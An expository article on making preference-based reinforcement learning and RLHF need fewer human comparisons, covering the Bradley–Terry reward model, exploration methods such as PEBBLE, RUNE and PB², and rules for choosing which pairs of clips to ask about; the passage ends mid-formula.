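# Reducing the number of human comparisons needed in preference-based reinforcement learning

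## How an agent learns from comparisons, and what the comparisons cost

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays a video game, using people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. Ordinarily, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing the agent does, and the agent looks for behaviour that earns a high total. In the preference-based form, a person instead looks at pairs of behaviours and picks the better one from each. A neural network learns to predict these picks, and its scores serve as the reward.

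The method suits tasks that people can judge easily but struggle to specify. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an evaluator taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip in under an hour by comparing clips. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand and got a clumsier flip. But faster computers do not make people quicker at comparing clips. Research on feedback efficiency, the performance an agent reaches per human comparison, tries to produce the same behaviour with fewer comparisons.

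### The loop

At every step the agent is in some state, chooses an action and arrives in a new state. Its policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as an example. The state is the picture on the screen, or a few successive pictures to capture motion. An action is one of the available moves, and the reward is the game's score. A segment is a short sequence of consecutive states and actions.

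Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method the form from which much later work starts. Their system runs three processes side by side:

1. Act. The policy runs in the environment and produces a record of behaviour. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward, and the reward model, the network that scores behaviour, supplies the reward.
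2. Ask. The program picks pairs of segments from the record and shows them to a person as short clips. The person chooses one, calls a tie, or clicks "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
3. Fit. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far, until the segments that people preferred tend to get the higher totals.

People have to keep comparing clips while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task, because the improving agent reached situations that the early clips did not show. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept repeating the same volley. The team therefore collected comparisons throughout training, at a decreasing rate. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy, and the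 rate of collection had halved after two million steps.

A reward that keeps changing also affects the choice of learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms learn only from behaviour that the current policy has just produced, while off-policy algorithms also reuse past experience stored in a replay buffer. This stored experience keeps its scores from earlier versions of the reward model, so Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms, which cope better with a changing reward. However, on-policy algorithms need a great deal of fresh experience, and Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argued in *PEBBLE* that this also increases the number of comparisons needed.

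### From answers to a reward

A person supplies a choice between two clips, and the agent needs a number for every step. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. Write R(A) for the reward model's scores added up over the steps of segment A. The assumption is that

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

When the totals are equal, the probability is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap in points between two players to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

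Fitting the reward model is then a matter of ordinary classification. Each answer contributes a cross-entropy loss,

loss = −( μ(A) log P(A preferred) + μ(B) log P(B preferred) ),

where μ puts 1 on the chosen segment and 0 on the other, or a half on each after a tie. Training moves the network's weights in whatever direction lowers the sum of these losses.

Suppose the reward model gives A a total of 3.0 and B a total of 2.0. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. The loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.31 if the person chooses A and −ln 0.269 = 1.31 if they choose B. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is 0.27 in size if they choose A and 0.73 if they choose B, so the unexpected answer narrows the gap nearly three times as strongly as the expected one widens it. Because the formula uses only the totals, every step in a segment gets the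 same correction to its score, and the answer doesn't identify which moment of the clip led to the choice.

People sometimes hit the wrong key even when the choice is obvious, and under the plain formula one slip can produce a very large loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. In the example, 0.731 becomes 0.708.

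The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the log-odds of people's preferences add up. If people prefer A to B with log-odds of 1, and B to C with log-odds of 1, they must prefer A to C with log-odds of 2, so preferences cannot be circular. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) tested this on 15,001 votes between 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers. Circular patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, while sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5%. The excess is statistically clear but small, since fitting the votes with the best single set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. The votes also pool many people and prompts, which can create circular patterns even if each person is consistent.

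However, the error can still be large in particular places when the average error is small. Xing constructs a three-item case in which every pairwise majority is correct, yet the fitted scores rank the second-best item first. This happens because people notice the difference between the two lower items far more readily than the difference between either of them and the best one.

### What one answer can carry

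A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) derives a lower bound from this by counting. An answer can at best halve the set of possibilities still open, so singling out one of N possible rankings takes at least log₂ N comparisons in the worst case. Ten items have 3,628,800 orderings and need at least 22. Seven hundred two-way answers hold at most 700 bits, roughly the storage that 88 characters of plain text take up. (A tie button raises the ceiling per answer to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.)

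Few answers reach the one-bit ceiling. If 0.731 is the right probability for a pair, the answer is partly predictable and carries at most 0.84 bits. An unpredictable answer can also reveal little. Xing separates hard comparisons into pairs of nearly equal worth and pairs with a large difference that the judge fails to notice. When judges miss the difference, their answers split evenly and reveal next to nothing about the reward. The same number of answers can therefore teach the program very different amounts, depending largely on which pairs it shows the person.

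Comparisons between segments of equal length can determine differences in reward but not its zero point, however many are collected. Adding 5 to the reward at every step raises both segments' totals by the same amount, so the gap between them, the predicted probability and the loss are unchanged. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the model's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread. The zero point doesn't matter when all episodes are the same length, but if an episode can end early, adding a positive constant would reward the agent just for keeping it going. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their tasks for a different reason, that such endings reveal information about the goal.

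*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that a judge who errs in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes reveals more about the reward than a judge who never errs. The frequency of the errors shows the size of the difference in reward, so a split of 73 to 27 means a difference of 1.0. A faultless judge reveals only the order of the options, which is not enough when actions have uncertain results. For example, knowing that A beats B and B beats C does not settle whether an even chance of A or C beats a certain B. The proof assumes unlimited answers and errors that follow the model exactly, so it establishes what each kind of answer could ever reveal, but not how fast a real project learns.

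### The bill in 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested their system on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the true reward from the agent. For most of the robot tasks, the judges were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm beforehand and worked from short written instructions. They compared clips 1 to 2 seconds long and took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer. Each robot task used 700 human comparisons and each Atari game used 5,500, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per experiment.

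The team ran the same tasks with a scripted teacher, a program that answers comparisons from a known reward function. The simplest version adds up the true reward in each segment and picks the segment with the higher total. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) explains that researchers rely on such programs because they answer instantly and because the known reward gives an exact measure of the agent's performance, which a human teacher can't provide. Much of the literature counts scripted answers, so anyone planning a budget needs to know how many human answers would be needed to replace them.

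In 2017 that rate was tolerable. On the robot tasks human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. On most Atari games they did as well or slightly worse, and often matched a scripted run with 40% fewer labels. There were exceptions in both directions:

- On Ant, a four-legged robot, people did clearly better than the script, apparently because their instructions told them to favour an upright posture.
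- In the driving game Enduro they rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent beat one that had trained on the real score.
- In Qbert the agent never got past the first level with human answers, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

These ratios are rough because each human result comes from a single run, while the scripted results average three or five runs, and because one of the researchers did the judging for two of the robot tasks.

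Clip length affected how much human time the comparisons took. Single frames would have required many more comparisons to reach the same result. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Very short clips wasted time because people needed a moment to work out what they were looking at. The team chose roughly the shortest clip for which judging time grew in proportion to length.

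### Two budgets

Learning from comparisons requires both human answers and steps of interaction with the environment. Feedback efficiency concerns the answers, while environment-sample efficiency is the performance an agent reaches per step of interaction. The amounts required can differ greatly. The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of an evaluator's time, but about 70 hours of simulated experience. In the Atari experiments, the agents trained for 50 million steps. People made 5,500 comparisons, each between two 25-step segments, so they saw at most 275,000 steps, or about half of one per cent of the training steps.

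Savings in environment steps are easy to confuse with savings in comparisons because papers usually plot performance against steps, with the number of comparisons fixed in advance. A curve that rises sooner on such a plot shows a saving in steps, but both methods may have used the same number of comparisons, and the slower one may catch up given enough steps. Measuring feedback efficiency requires varying the number of comparisons. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compare agents under different maximum numbers of queries and express each agent's return as a fraction of what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves with the true reward. Some recent work addresses the two goals separately. For example, *SENIOR* (2025), a method for robot manipulation, has one component for choosing pairs that people can compare easily and another for exploring efficiently.

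Whether human answers or environment steps are the tighter limit depends on what each costs. In a simulator, steps use electricity and a little time. On a physical robot, they cause wear and need supervision, so a method that saves 200 answers but takes a million extra steps may not be worthwhile. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing. From this they concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further was already bringing diminishing returns.

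### The same loop with a language model

When the agent is a language model, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The prompt is the state and a whole response is the action. A judge compares two responses to the same prompt, the reward model learns to score a response given its prompt, and the same logistic formula turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. Robot segments usually start from different states, but the two responses share a prompt, so any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out. The comparisons therefore rank responses to the same prompt but do not show whether a good response to one prompt is worth more than a good response to another.

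The number of comparisons rose quickly when the method was applied to text. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports 60,000 human labels for summarization alone. The models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text because the labelers had preferred this. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to summarization again with a large, high-quality set of comparisons, and significantly improved summary quality.

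Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model. It handles style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, while a different kind of reinforcement learning covers tasks whose answers a program can check. The term "on-policy" is used more loosely for language models, to mean that the compared responses come from the current family of models, not necessarily the latest version. Judges often grade how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers have commonly reduced the grade to a plain choice before training the reward model, so each answer again provides at most one bit of information.

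Prices are now much higher than in 2017. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, and expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of quality problems. The argument that computing already costs about as much as the labour applied to minimum-wage contractors comparing two-second clips of Atari games, so it gives language-model developers no reason to stop economising on comparisons.

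## Producing varied behaviour to ask about, and reusing it

An untrained agent picks its actions more or less at random. A simulated robot in this state twitches, falls over and stays down, so its clips look much alike. A person asked which of two such clips is closer to walking can only guess, and the guess uses up a comparison just as a useful answer would. Lee and colleagues saw this as the reason earlier systems needed so many comparisons before their agents made any progress. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPEAR* that the problem is circular, because the agent needs a reward before it can produce behaviour related to the task, and the reward model needs such behaviour before it can learn the reward.

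Wu and colleagues also measured how quickly judgements become less accurate as clips grow more alike. They had five vision-language models, which take images and text as input, compare two moments from one recording of a robot doing a task. The models could decline to answer. When the moments were 1 to 5 frames apart, the models declined 76% of the time, and only 62% of their answers were right. An answer that reliable carries about 0.04 bits of information about which clip is better. At gaps of 31 frames or more, which only two of the four tasks had, the models declined 28% of the time and were almost always right when they answered.

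Human judges also struggle to compare behaviours with similar true rewards. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) collected 60 human answers at each of several gaps in true reward, and the answers matched the true reward less often as the gap shrank. The judges were the researchers, who knew the tasks well, so newcomers would be unlikely to do better.

### Exploring before the first question

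PEBBLE, the system that Lee and colleagues published in 2021, has the agent explore before anyone judges it. It works in four steps:

1. Explore. For 10,000 steps the agent gets a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Nobody answers any questions.
2. Ask and fit. A teacher compares a batch of segment pairs, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far.
3. Relabel. The program goes through the whole replay buffer and replaces every stored reward with the new reward model's score.
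4. Act and learn. The agent gathers new experience and improves its policy from old and new experience together. After a fixed number of steps the program returns to step 2, until the budget of comparisons runs out.

The reward in step 1 aims at high state entropy, H(s) = −E[log p(s)], where p(s) is the density of the agent's visits around state s. Entropy is high when the agent spreads its visits over many states and low when it keeps returning to a few. Nobody can compute p(s) directly for a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds, so PEBBLE estimates it from distances:

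r(s) = log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖,

where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th closest state to s in the replay buffer and the bars stand for straight-line distance. To see why this works, imagine a ball around s that just reaches the k-th neighbour. It holds k of the N stored states, so the density near s is roughly k/N divided by the ball's volume. In q dimensions the volume grows as the q-th power of the distance d, which makes −log p(s) equal to q log d plus a constant. States with distant neighbours are therefore the rarely visited ones, and an agent that seeks them out raises the entropy. Because of the logarithm, doubling the distance always adds 0.69 to the reward, whether the neighbour was close or far to begin with.

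On two of the locomotion tasks, PEBBLE used 1,400 comparisons in batches of 140, one batch every 20,000 steps. Without the exploration phase, the first batch, a tenth of the total, would be used to compare flailing movements with each other.

### Why old experience needs new scores

PEBBLE trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. SAC uses the steps in the replay buffer, each stored with its reward, to train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state. The critic's target is the stored reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next state.

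This fails if the stored rewards come from different versions of the reward model. Suppose the first version gave a crouching posture 0.6 per step, and after another batch of answers the new version gives it −0.4. If half the stored crouches have the old score and half have the new one, the critic learns the average, 0.1, as the immediate reward. The error spreads because the target for every state that leads to a crouch includes the critic's estimate for the crouch. As a result, the policy keeps returning to a posture that people have already judged unfavourably.

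Relabelling removes the conflict by recomputing every stored reward. The reward model can score any state and action at any time, so this requires no new environment steps or human answers. Relabelling also lets the critic learn the actual task from those first 10,000 steps, even though the agent gathered them while seeking novelty. An on-policy agent can start from the policy that exploration produced, but it cannot reuse the experience.

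### What PEBBLE saved

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated locomotion tasks (Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped), with ten runs each and a scripted teacher. The baseline was the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, rebuilt on PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. Each method was measured against a version that used the same learning algorithm but had access to the true reward. PEBBLE matched its true-reward version with 1,400 comparisons, while the baseline fell short of its own with up to 2,100. The plots show the baseline's final performance, so its slower progress per step does not explain the gap.

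However, the two systems differ in three ways: the exploration phase, the off-policy learning and the rule for choosing pairs, which Lee and colleagues tested separately. Giving the baseline the same exploration phase improved it on Walker and Quadruped, so part of the saving does not depend on the replay buffer. They also added PEBBLE's parts one at a time on Quadruped, with 1,400 comparisons. Relabelling brought a large improvement, and then adding exploration made learning faster and the final result better.

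On six simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, PEBBLE again matched training on the true reward, but with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons. Contractors in 2017 needed 3 to 5 seconds per answer, and at that rate 50,000 answers would take 42 to 69 hours. PEBBLE's results are weaker with more realistic budgets. In the experiments of *SENIOR*, it had between 250 and 1,000 comparisons per task, and its average success rate over six Meta-World tasks was 53%.

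Lee and colleagues also did some of the judging themselves, from one-second clips and with at most an hour of human time per behaviour. A cart learned to swing a pole from 50 comparisons, and the Quadruped learned to wave a front leg from 200. A one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50, compared with about 900 for the backflip in 2017. These results are demonstrations more than measurements, because no true reward exists for waving a leg and the judges had built the system. The most telling result is on the Walker, where an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward got top scores by walking on one leg, while one trained on 200 human comparisons walked on two.

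### Is a distant state a different behaviour?

The entropy reward measures distance between lists of numbers, and a person judges videos. A robot can visit thousands of distinct combinations of joint angles and speeds that all look like thrashing. Mu and colleagues make this objection and propose learning skills before the first question. Their policy receives an extra input z, a code for a skill, and the agent's reward is

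log q(s | z) − log p(s),

where q is a learned estimate of how often skill z leads to state s. The first term is high for states typical of the skill in use, the second for states that are rare overall. An agent that scores well on both has a repertoire of behaviours that an observer can tell apart.

Mu and colleagues tested the idea on a running Quadruped, with a scripted teacher that answers at random when two behaviours earn similar rewards. Skill learning gave a large gain over an agent with no pre-training, but this does not show that skills beat state entropy. The skills also took 500,000 to 1,000,000 steps to learn, while the PEBBLE runs in the same study explored for 9,000. That difference hardly matters in a simulator, but the physical robot that Wu and colleagues used needs about a second per step. At that rate, 9,000 steps take two and a half hours and 500,000 take nearly six days.

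Wu and colleagues make early exploration depend on the task. A vision-language model uses the task description to write a rough reward program based on quantities a robot can measure, such as the distance between gripper and handle. The agent trains on this reward until it stops improving, then switches to the reward model that has meanwhile been learning from comparisons. After the switch, periods of random action interrupt the learned policy, less often as training goes on. In a test with a simulated judge, the final success rate was 25% with neither the rough reward nor the random periods, 67% with the rough reward alone, 74% with the random periods alone and 88% with both. The large gain from the random periods suggests that behaviour becomes less varied again after a good start.

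### Exploring where the reward is uncertain

An exploration phase happens once, and afterwards the agent pursues whatever the reward model favours. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep exploration going with a bonus they call RUNE. PEBBLE already trains an ensemble of three reward models, which start from different random weights and see the answers in different random batches. Where people have answered many questions, the three should agree. Where they disagree, the answers have not yet settled the reward. RUNE pays the agent to go there:

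total reward = mean of the three scores + β × standard deviation of the three scores.

If the models score a step at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.24. The weight β starts at 0.05, so the bonus is initially about 0.012, and β shrinks exponentially during training. A bonus this small decides only between options that look about equally good. Because the three models change with every batch of answers, the program relabels the stored bonuses along with the rewards.

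Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE and varied the number of comparisons. They used a scripted teacher that made no errors and ran each setting five times. The table gives the success rates at the end of training.

| Meta-World task | Full budget | PEBBLE, full budget | PEBBLE, half budget | With RUNE, half budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
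| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 66% | 64% | 80% |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Door Close | 1,000 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 94% | 86% | 99% |

In every row, agents trained with RUNE on half the comparisons did at least as well as agents trained without it on all of them, so RUNE saved answers as well as steps. On Door Open, the learned reward also ended up closer to the true one, which fits the idea that the agent had collected behaviour that was more useful to ask about.

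These results come from only five runs, though. PEBBLE's 80% on Door Close has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is exactly what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give, so the difference in that row may be due to one unlucky run. The team also tried three rates of decay for β and reported the best results. This tuning takes no human effort with a scripted teacher, but with people every trial run needs its own set of answers.

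Later results are less favourable. In the *SENIOR* experiments, with 250 to 1,000 comparisons per task, RUNE averaged 60% against PEBBLE's 53%, but on Door Lock it reached only 54% against PEBBLE's 82%. A map of the states visited on Door Lock shows no concentration around the lock. Reward models can disagree about any part of the workspace that the comparisons haven't covered, including parts irrelevant to the task. *SENIOR* uses a different bonus, the density of a position in the clips already judged divided by the density of the agent's visits there. This draws the agent to places that appear in the comparisons but that it has seldom visited. With this bonus, the agent's visits had begun to concentrate around the lock by 200,000 steps. The full method, which also chooses its pairs differently, averaged 86% when added to PEBBLE.

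All these bonuses apply only to states the agent has already reached. An agent with a learned model of its environment can instead plan a route to informative states.

### Several agents instead of one

A single policy tends to settle into one way of doing things, and then both clips in a pair show it. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, train three agents on one shared reward model and take the clips for comparison from different agents. One agent, the anchor, only maximises the learned reward. Each of the others receives

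r(s, a) + λ log q(i | s),

where q(i | s) is the probability that a separate network, the discriminator, assigns to agent i after seeing only the state s. If the three agents behave alike, the discriminator can only guess, and log(1/3) is −1.10. If it picks out the right agent with 90% confidence, the term rises to −0.11. The agents thus earn more by being recognisable. They get this bonus only while their return under the learned reward is at least 90% of the anchor's, so being different does not excuse being bad. After each batch of answers the other agents copy the anchor's networks, and the bonus pauses for about 5,000 steps while everyone adapts to the new reward.

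Driss and colleagues tested PB² against other methods with very few comparisons on two navigation tasks, using a simulated teacher and five runs each. In an open square, with 4 comparisons, PB² averaged a return of −211, against −324 for PEBBLE and −360 for RUNE (closer to zero is better). With 10 comparisons, two other methods did better than PB². In a maze, PB² was the worst of the five methods with 8 comparisons and the best with 12, 16 and 20, where it reached 146 against 111 for the runner-up. Runs varied enough that PB² overlaps with its nearest rival at every budget, so these results support the idea but are not conclusive.

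In one maze run, the reward model favoured the upper left of the maze, a dead end, after the first 4 comparisons. QPA, a single-agent method that asks about the agent's recent behaviour, still had its agent there after 20. PB² used three agents with a shared reward model, and one of them had found a better route by the twelfth comparison. The teacher could then compare that route with the other two agents' behaviour. The reward model changed, and by the sixteenth comparison all three agents were heading in the right direction.

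PB² shows its clearest gain when the teacher makes mistakes. In ten runs of a walking task with a budget of 100 comparisons, the simulated teacher answered at random whenever two returns were within 10% of each other. PB² reached a return of about 750, QPA about 400 and PEBBLE about 350. With a teacher that never errs, PB² and QPA performed about equally across the locomotion tasks. PB²'s advantage therefore seems to come from clips that differ enough to judge, although no human judge has compared them.

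Driss and colleagues also removed the discriminator and gave each agent its own member of a reward-model ensemble, hoping that different rewards would produce different behaviour. The members turned out nearly the same, the agents' paths overlapped, and the result was about as good as QPA. This could be a problem for RUNE, whose bonus depends on disagreement between ensemble members. If the members agree while people's preferences are still unknown, the bonus fades too early.

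Adding agents helps only up to a point. On the walking task, three or four agents worked best, because each batch has ten comparisons and a larger group leaves too few for each agent. Each extra agent also needs its own training and replay buffer.

### How the failure shows

The first sign of too little variety is that the judges find pairs of clips hard to label. *SENIOR* notes that people struggle with clips in which the robot hardly moves and with pairs in which both robots move in the same direction. If such pairs fill the early batches, the exploration phase was too short or sought the wrong kind of variety. If they come back later, the policy's behaviour has become less varied.

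Recording "equal" and "can't tell" answers shows how many questions are wasted. Wu and colleagues ran an existing method, which picks pairs at random, until the robot could open a drawer 30% of the time. This took 1,640 questions, and the AI judge declined 55.5% of them, leaving 729 usable answers. Without a tie button, the same waste goes unrecorded because the judge's guesses enter the training data as preferences.

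A reward model that is accurate only on old behaviour is hard to notice, because its average accuracy over all the answers can stay high while the agent moves into situations that no comparison has covered, as happened with the Pong agents of 2017. Relabelling doesn't prevent this, because it makes the stored rewards agree with the current model whether or not the model is right. A simple check is to have the reward model predict each new batch of answers before training on it. If it does well on old batches but little better than chance on the new one, it is no longer accurate on the agent's current behaviour.

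But a reward model's good score on new answers can be misleading if every clip comes from one narrow policy. In the maze, the model could correctly predict every comparison between two paths in the upper left and still be wrong about where the agent should go.

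## Choosing the pairs whose answers would teach most

Once an agent has produced varied behaviour, the program still has to choose which pairs to show people. A thousand segments form 499,500 possible pairs, but the robot experiments of 2017 were limited to 700 comparisons. Most programs score a sample of candidate pairs using a rule called an acquisition function, then ask about the highest-scoring ones. Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidates for every comparison they needed and showed people the top tenth.

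The point of asking is to end up with a better agent, so the ideal score is the expected value of information: how much the answer would improve the agent, averaged over the possible answers. Write V for the highest return that any policy can expect, given what the answers so far reveal about the reward. Then

value of a pair = P(first clip wins) × V(if it wins) + P(second clip wins) × V(if it wins) − V(now).

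A pair has no value if the agent would behave the same way after either answer. To compute a pair's value, the program would have to refit the reward model and retrain the agent once for each of the two possible answers. With ten candidate pairs for each of 700 comparisons, that makes 14,000 training runs. Lee and colleagues call this calculation intractable. Programs instead use scores that take less computation and measure how uncertain the reward model is.

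### Five ways to score a pair

Suppose the program has M reward models that all fit the answers so far, such as the members of an ensemble. Model i predicts with probability pᵢ that the judge will prefer the first clip, and p̄ is the average of these predictions. The entropy of a two-way answer with probability p is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain.

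Uniform sampling picks each of N candidate pairs with probability 1/N. It needs no ensemble or extra computation, so a more elaborate rule is worth using only if it does better.

Predictive entropy scores a pair by h(p̄). It favours pairs whose answers the models, taken together, can't predict.

Ensemble disagreement is the variance of the models' predictions, (1/M) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)². Christiano and colleagues used it to choose pairs, with an ensemble of three reward models. Some versions count only which clip each model favours, so three models can produce only two scores, one for a unanimous vote and one for a two-to-one vote.

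Volume removal treats each model as a candidate for the true reward and gives it a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. An answer multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that answer, so the total shrinks. The score is the expected loss of weight,

p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄).

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) uses a more cautious version of volume removal. It scores each pair by the smaller of the amounts that its two possible answers would remove, min(p̄, 1 − p̄). Both versions depend only on p̄ and peak at 0.5, so for two-way comparisons volume removal ranks pairs exactly as predictive entropy does.

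Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty about which candidate is right:

information gain = H(reward) − average of H(reward | answer),

where H is entropy over the candidates. The idea comes from optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing what to measure. Computed this way, the score requires updating the weights of all the candidates for every pair and every possible answer. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid this by using the fact that an answer tells exactly as much about the reward as the reward tells about the answer. The same quantity is therefore

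information gain = h(p̄) − (1/M) Σ h(pᵢ),

and the program needs only the current predictions. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known, because judges are inconsistent. Subtracting it leaves the epistemic uncertainty, the part that more answers would reduce.

### A worked example

Take four equally likely reward models and three candidate pairs.

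| Pair | Predicted chance that the first clip wins | Predictive entropy (bits) | Disagreement (variance) | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.2025 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.0125 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

The average prediction is 0.5 for both A and B, so predictive entropy and volume removal score them equally. But all four models predict 0.5 for A, so the answer can't favour one model over another. For B, each model assigns a high probability to one answer, with an entropy of only 0.29 bits, but the models differ on which answer is more likely. The information gain for B is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

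Updating the weights gives the same result. Each model starts with a weight of 25%. If the judge picks the first clip of pair B, the two models that predicted 0.95 rise to 47.5% each and the other two fall to 2.5% each. The entropy over the four models drops from 2 bits to 1.29, again a gain of 0.71. For pair A, an answer halves every weight, which counts as a large removal of volume, but each model still has a quarter of the remaining weight.

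Disagreement ranks the three pairs in the same order as information gain, but the two rankings don't always match. Predictions of 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.010 and an information gain of 0.03 bits. Predictions of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.19 have a smaller variance, 0.006, but a larger gain, 0.07 bits. When predictions are close to 0 or 1, a small difference in probability can separate models with very different reward estimates.

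### Questions that nobody can answer

A program that relies on entropy alone may use up its comparisons on pairs like A, in which the two clips are equally good. Houlsby and colleagues explain that the rule was designed for measurements that are equally noisy everywhere. The second term of the information gain is then the same for every candidate, so dropping it doesn't affect which one is chosen. In comparisons, the noise depends on the pair, so a rule that ignores it keeps returning to borderline cases.

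*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right, the question that splits the range in half is whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, a difference no one can see. The paper also proves that showing the same clip twice earns the highest possible score under volume removal. Earlier programs had worked only because their search for the best pair stopped at other pairs, which happened to be more informative. Information gain gives two identical clips a score of zero, the lowest possible.

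In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on, when questions were chosen by information gain rather than volume removal, and the program learned faster. In the 2019 study by Bıyık and colleagues, people reported that the questions chosen by information gain were easier to answer, both in simulations and with a physical robot.

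Experiments with a scripted teacher that never errs can hide this problem, because the teacher answers correctly even when a pair is nearly tied. PEBBLE chose its pairs by predictive entropy in most experiments, and its benchmark results used such a teacher. People judging the same pairs would have had to guess on many of them.

Information gain can also be used to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each pair's score, based for example on the time a person needs to answer. They prove that the program should stop exactly when every remaining pair has a negative score. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, the program should ask about pair B but not pair C. The penalty is hard to set because a bit of information about the reward doesn't always improve the agent's performance by the same amount. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) makes the related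 criticism that information gain about a model's parameters doesn't depend on which inputs the model will have to make predictions for. For an agent, those inputs are the behaviours it is likely to show.

### Choosing several pairs at once

Programs usually send comparisons to the judge in batches, because retraining the reward model after every answer would keep the judge waiting. Batches also let several people answer at the same time. But the pairs with the highest scores make a poor batch. A small change to a clip changes the pair's score only slightly, so the other high-scoring pairs are often near-copies of the top one.

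In the worked example, adding a near-copy of pair B to the batch gains little information. The copy has the same four predictions as B and also scores 0.71 bits on its own. But once the judge has answered B, the copy's answer is about 90% predictable and adds only 0.17 bits, so the two questions yield 0.88 bits together. Replacing the copy with a pair whose predictions are 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95 raises the total to 1.43 bits, because this pair splits the models into different groups and its answer is still worth 0.71 bits after the first one.

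Finding the best batch exactly is out of the question. There are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 pairs from 200. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore use shortcuts. They describe each clip by a few features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane, and each pair by the difference between its two clips' features. The program scores 500,000 pairs, keeps the top 200 and picks ten of these by one of four methods:

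- Greedy selection takes the ten highest scores and ignores similarity.
- Medoid selection sorts the 200 pairs into ten clusters and takes the most central pair of each.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same, but only with pairs on the outer edge of the cloud, which tend to lie further apart.
- Successive elimination finds the two most similar pairs, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left.

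Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, switched from volume removal to information gain and added a fifth method, which uses a determinantal point process. This is a probability distribution over sets that gives more weight to sets of dissimilar items. In its simplest form, the weight of a batch of two pairs with scores q₁ and q₂ is proportional to

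q₁² q₂² (1 − s²),

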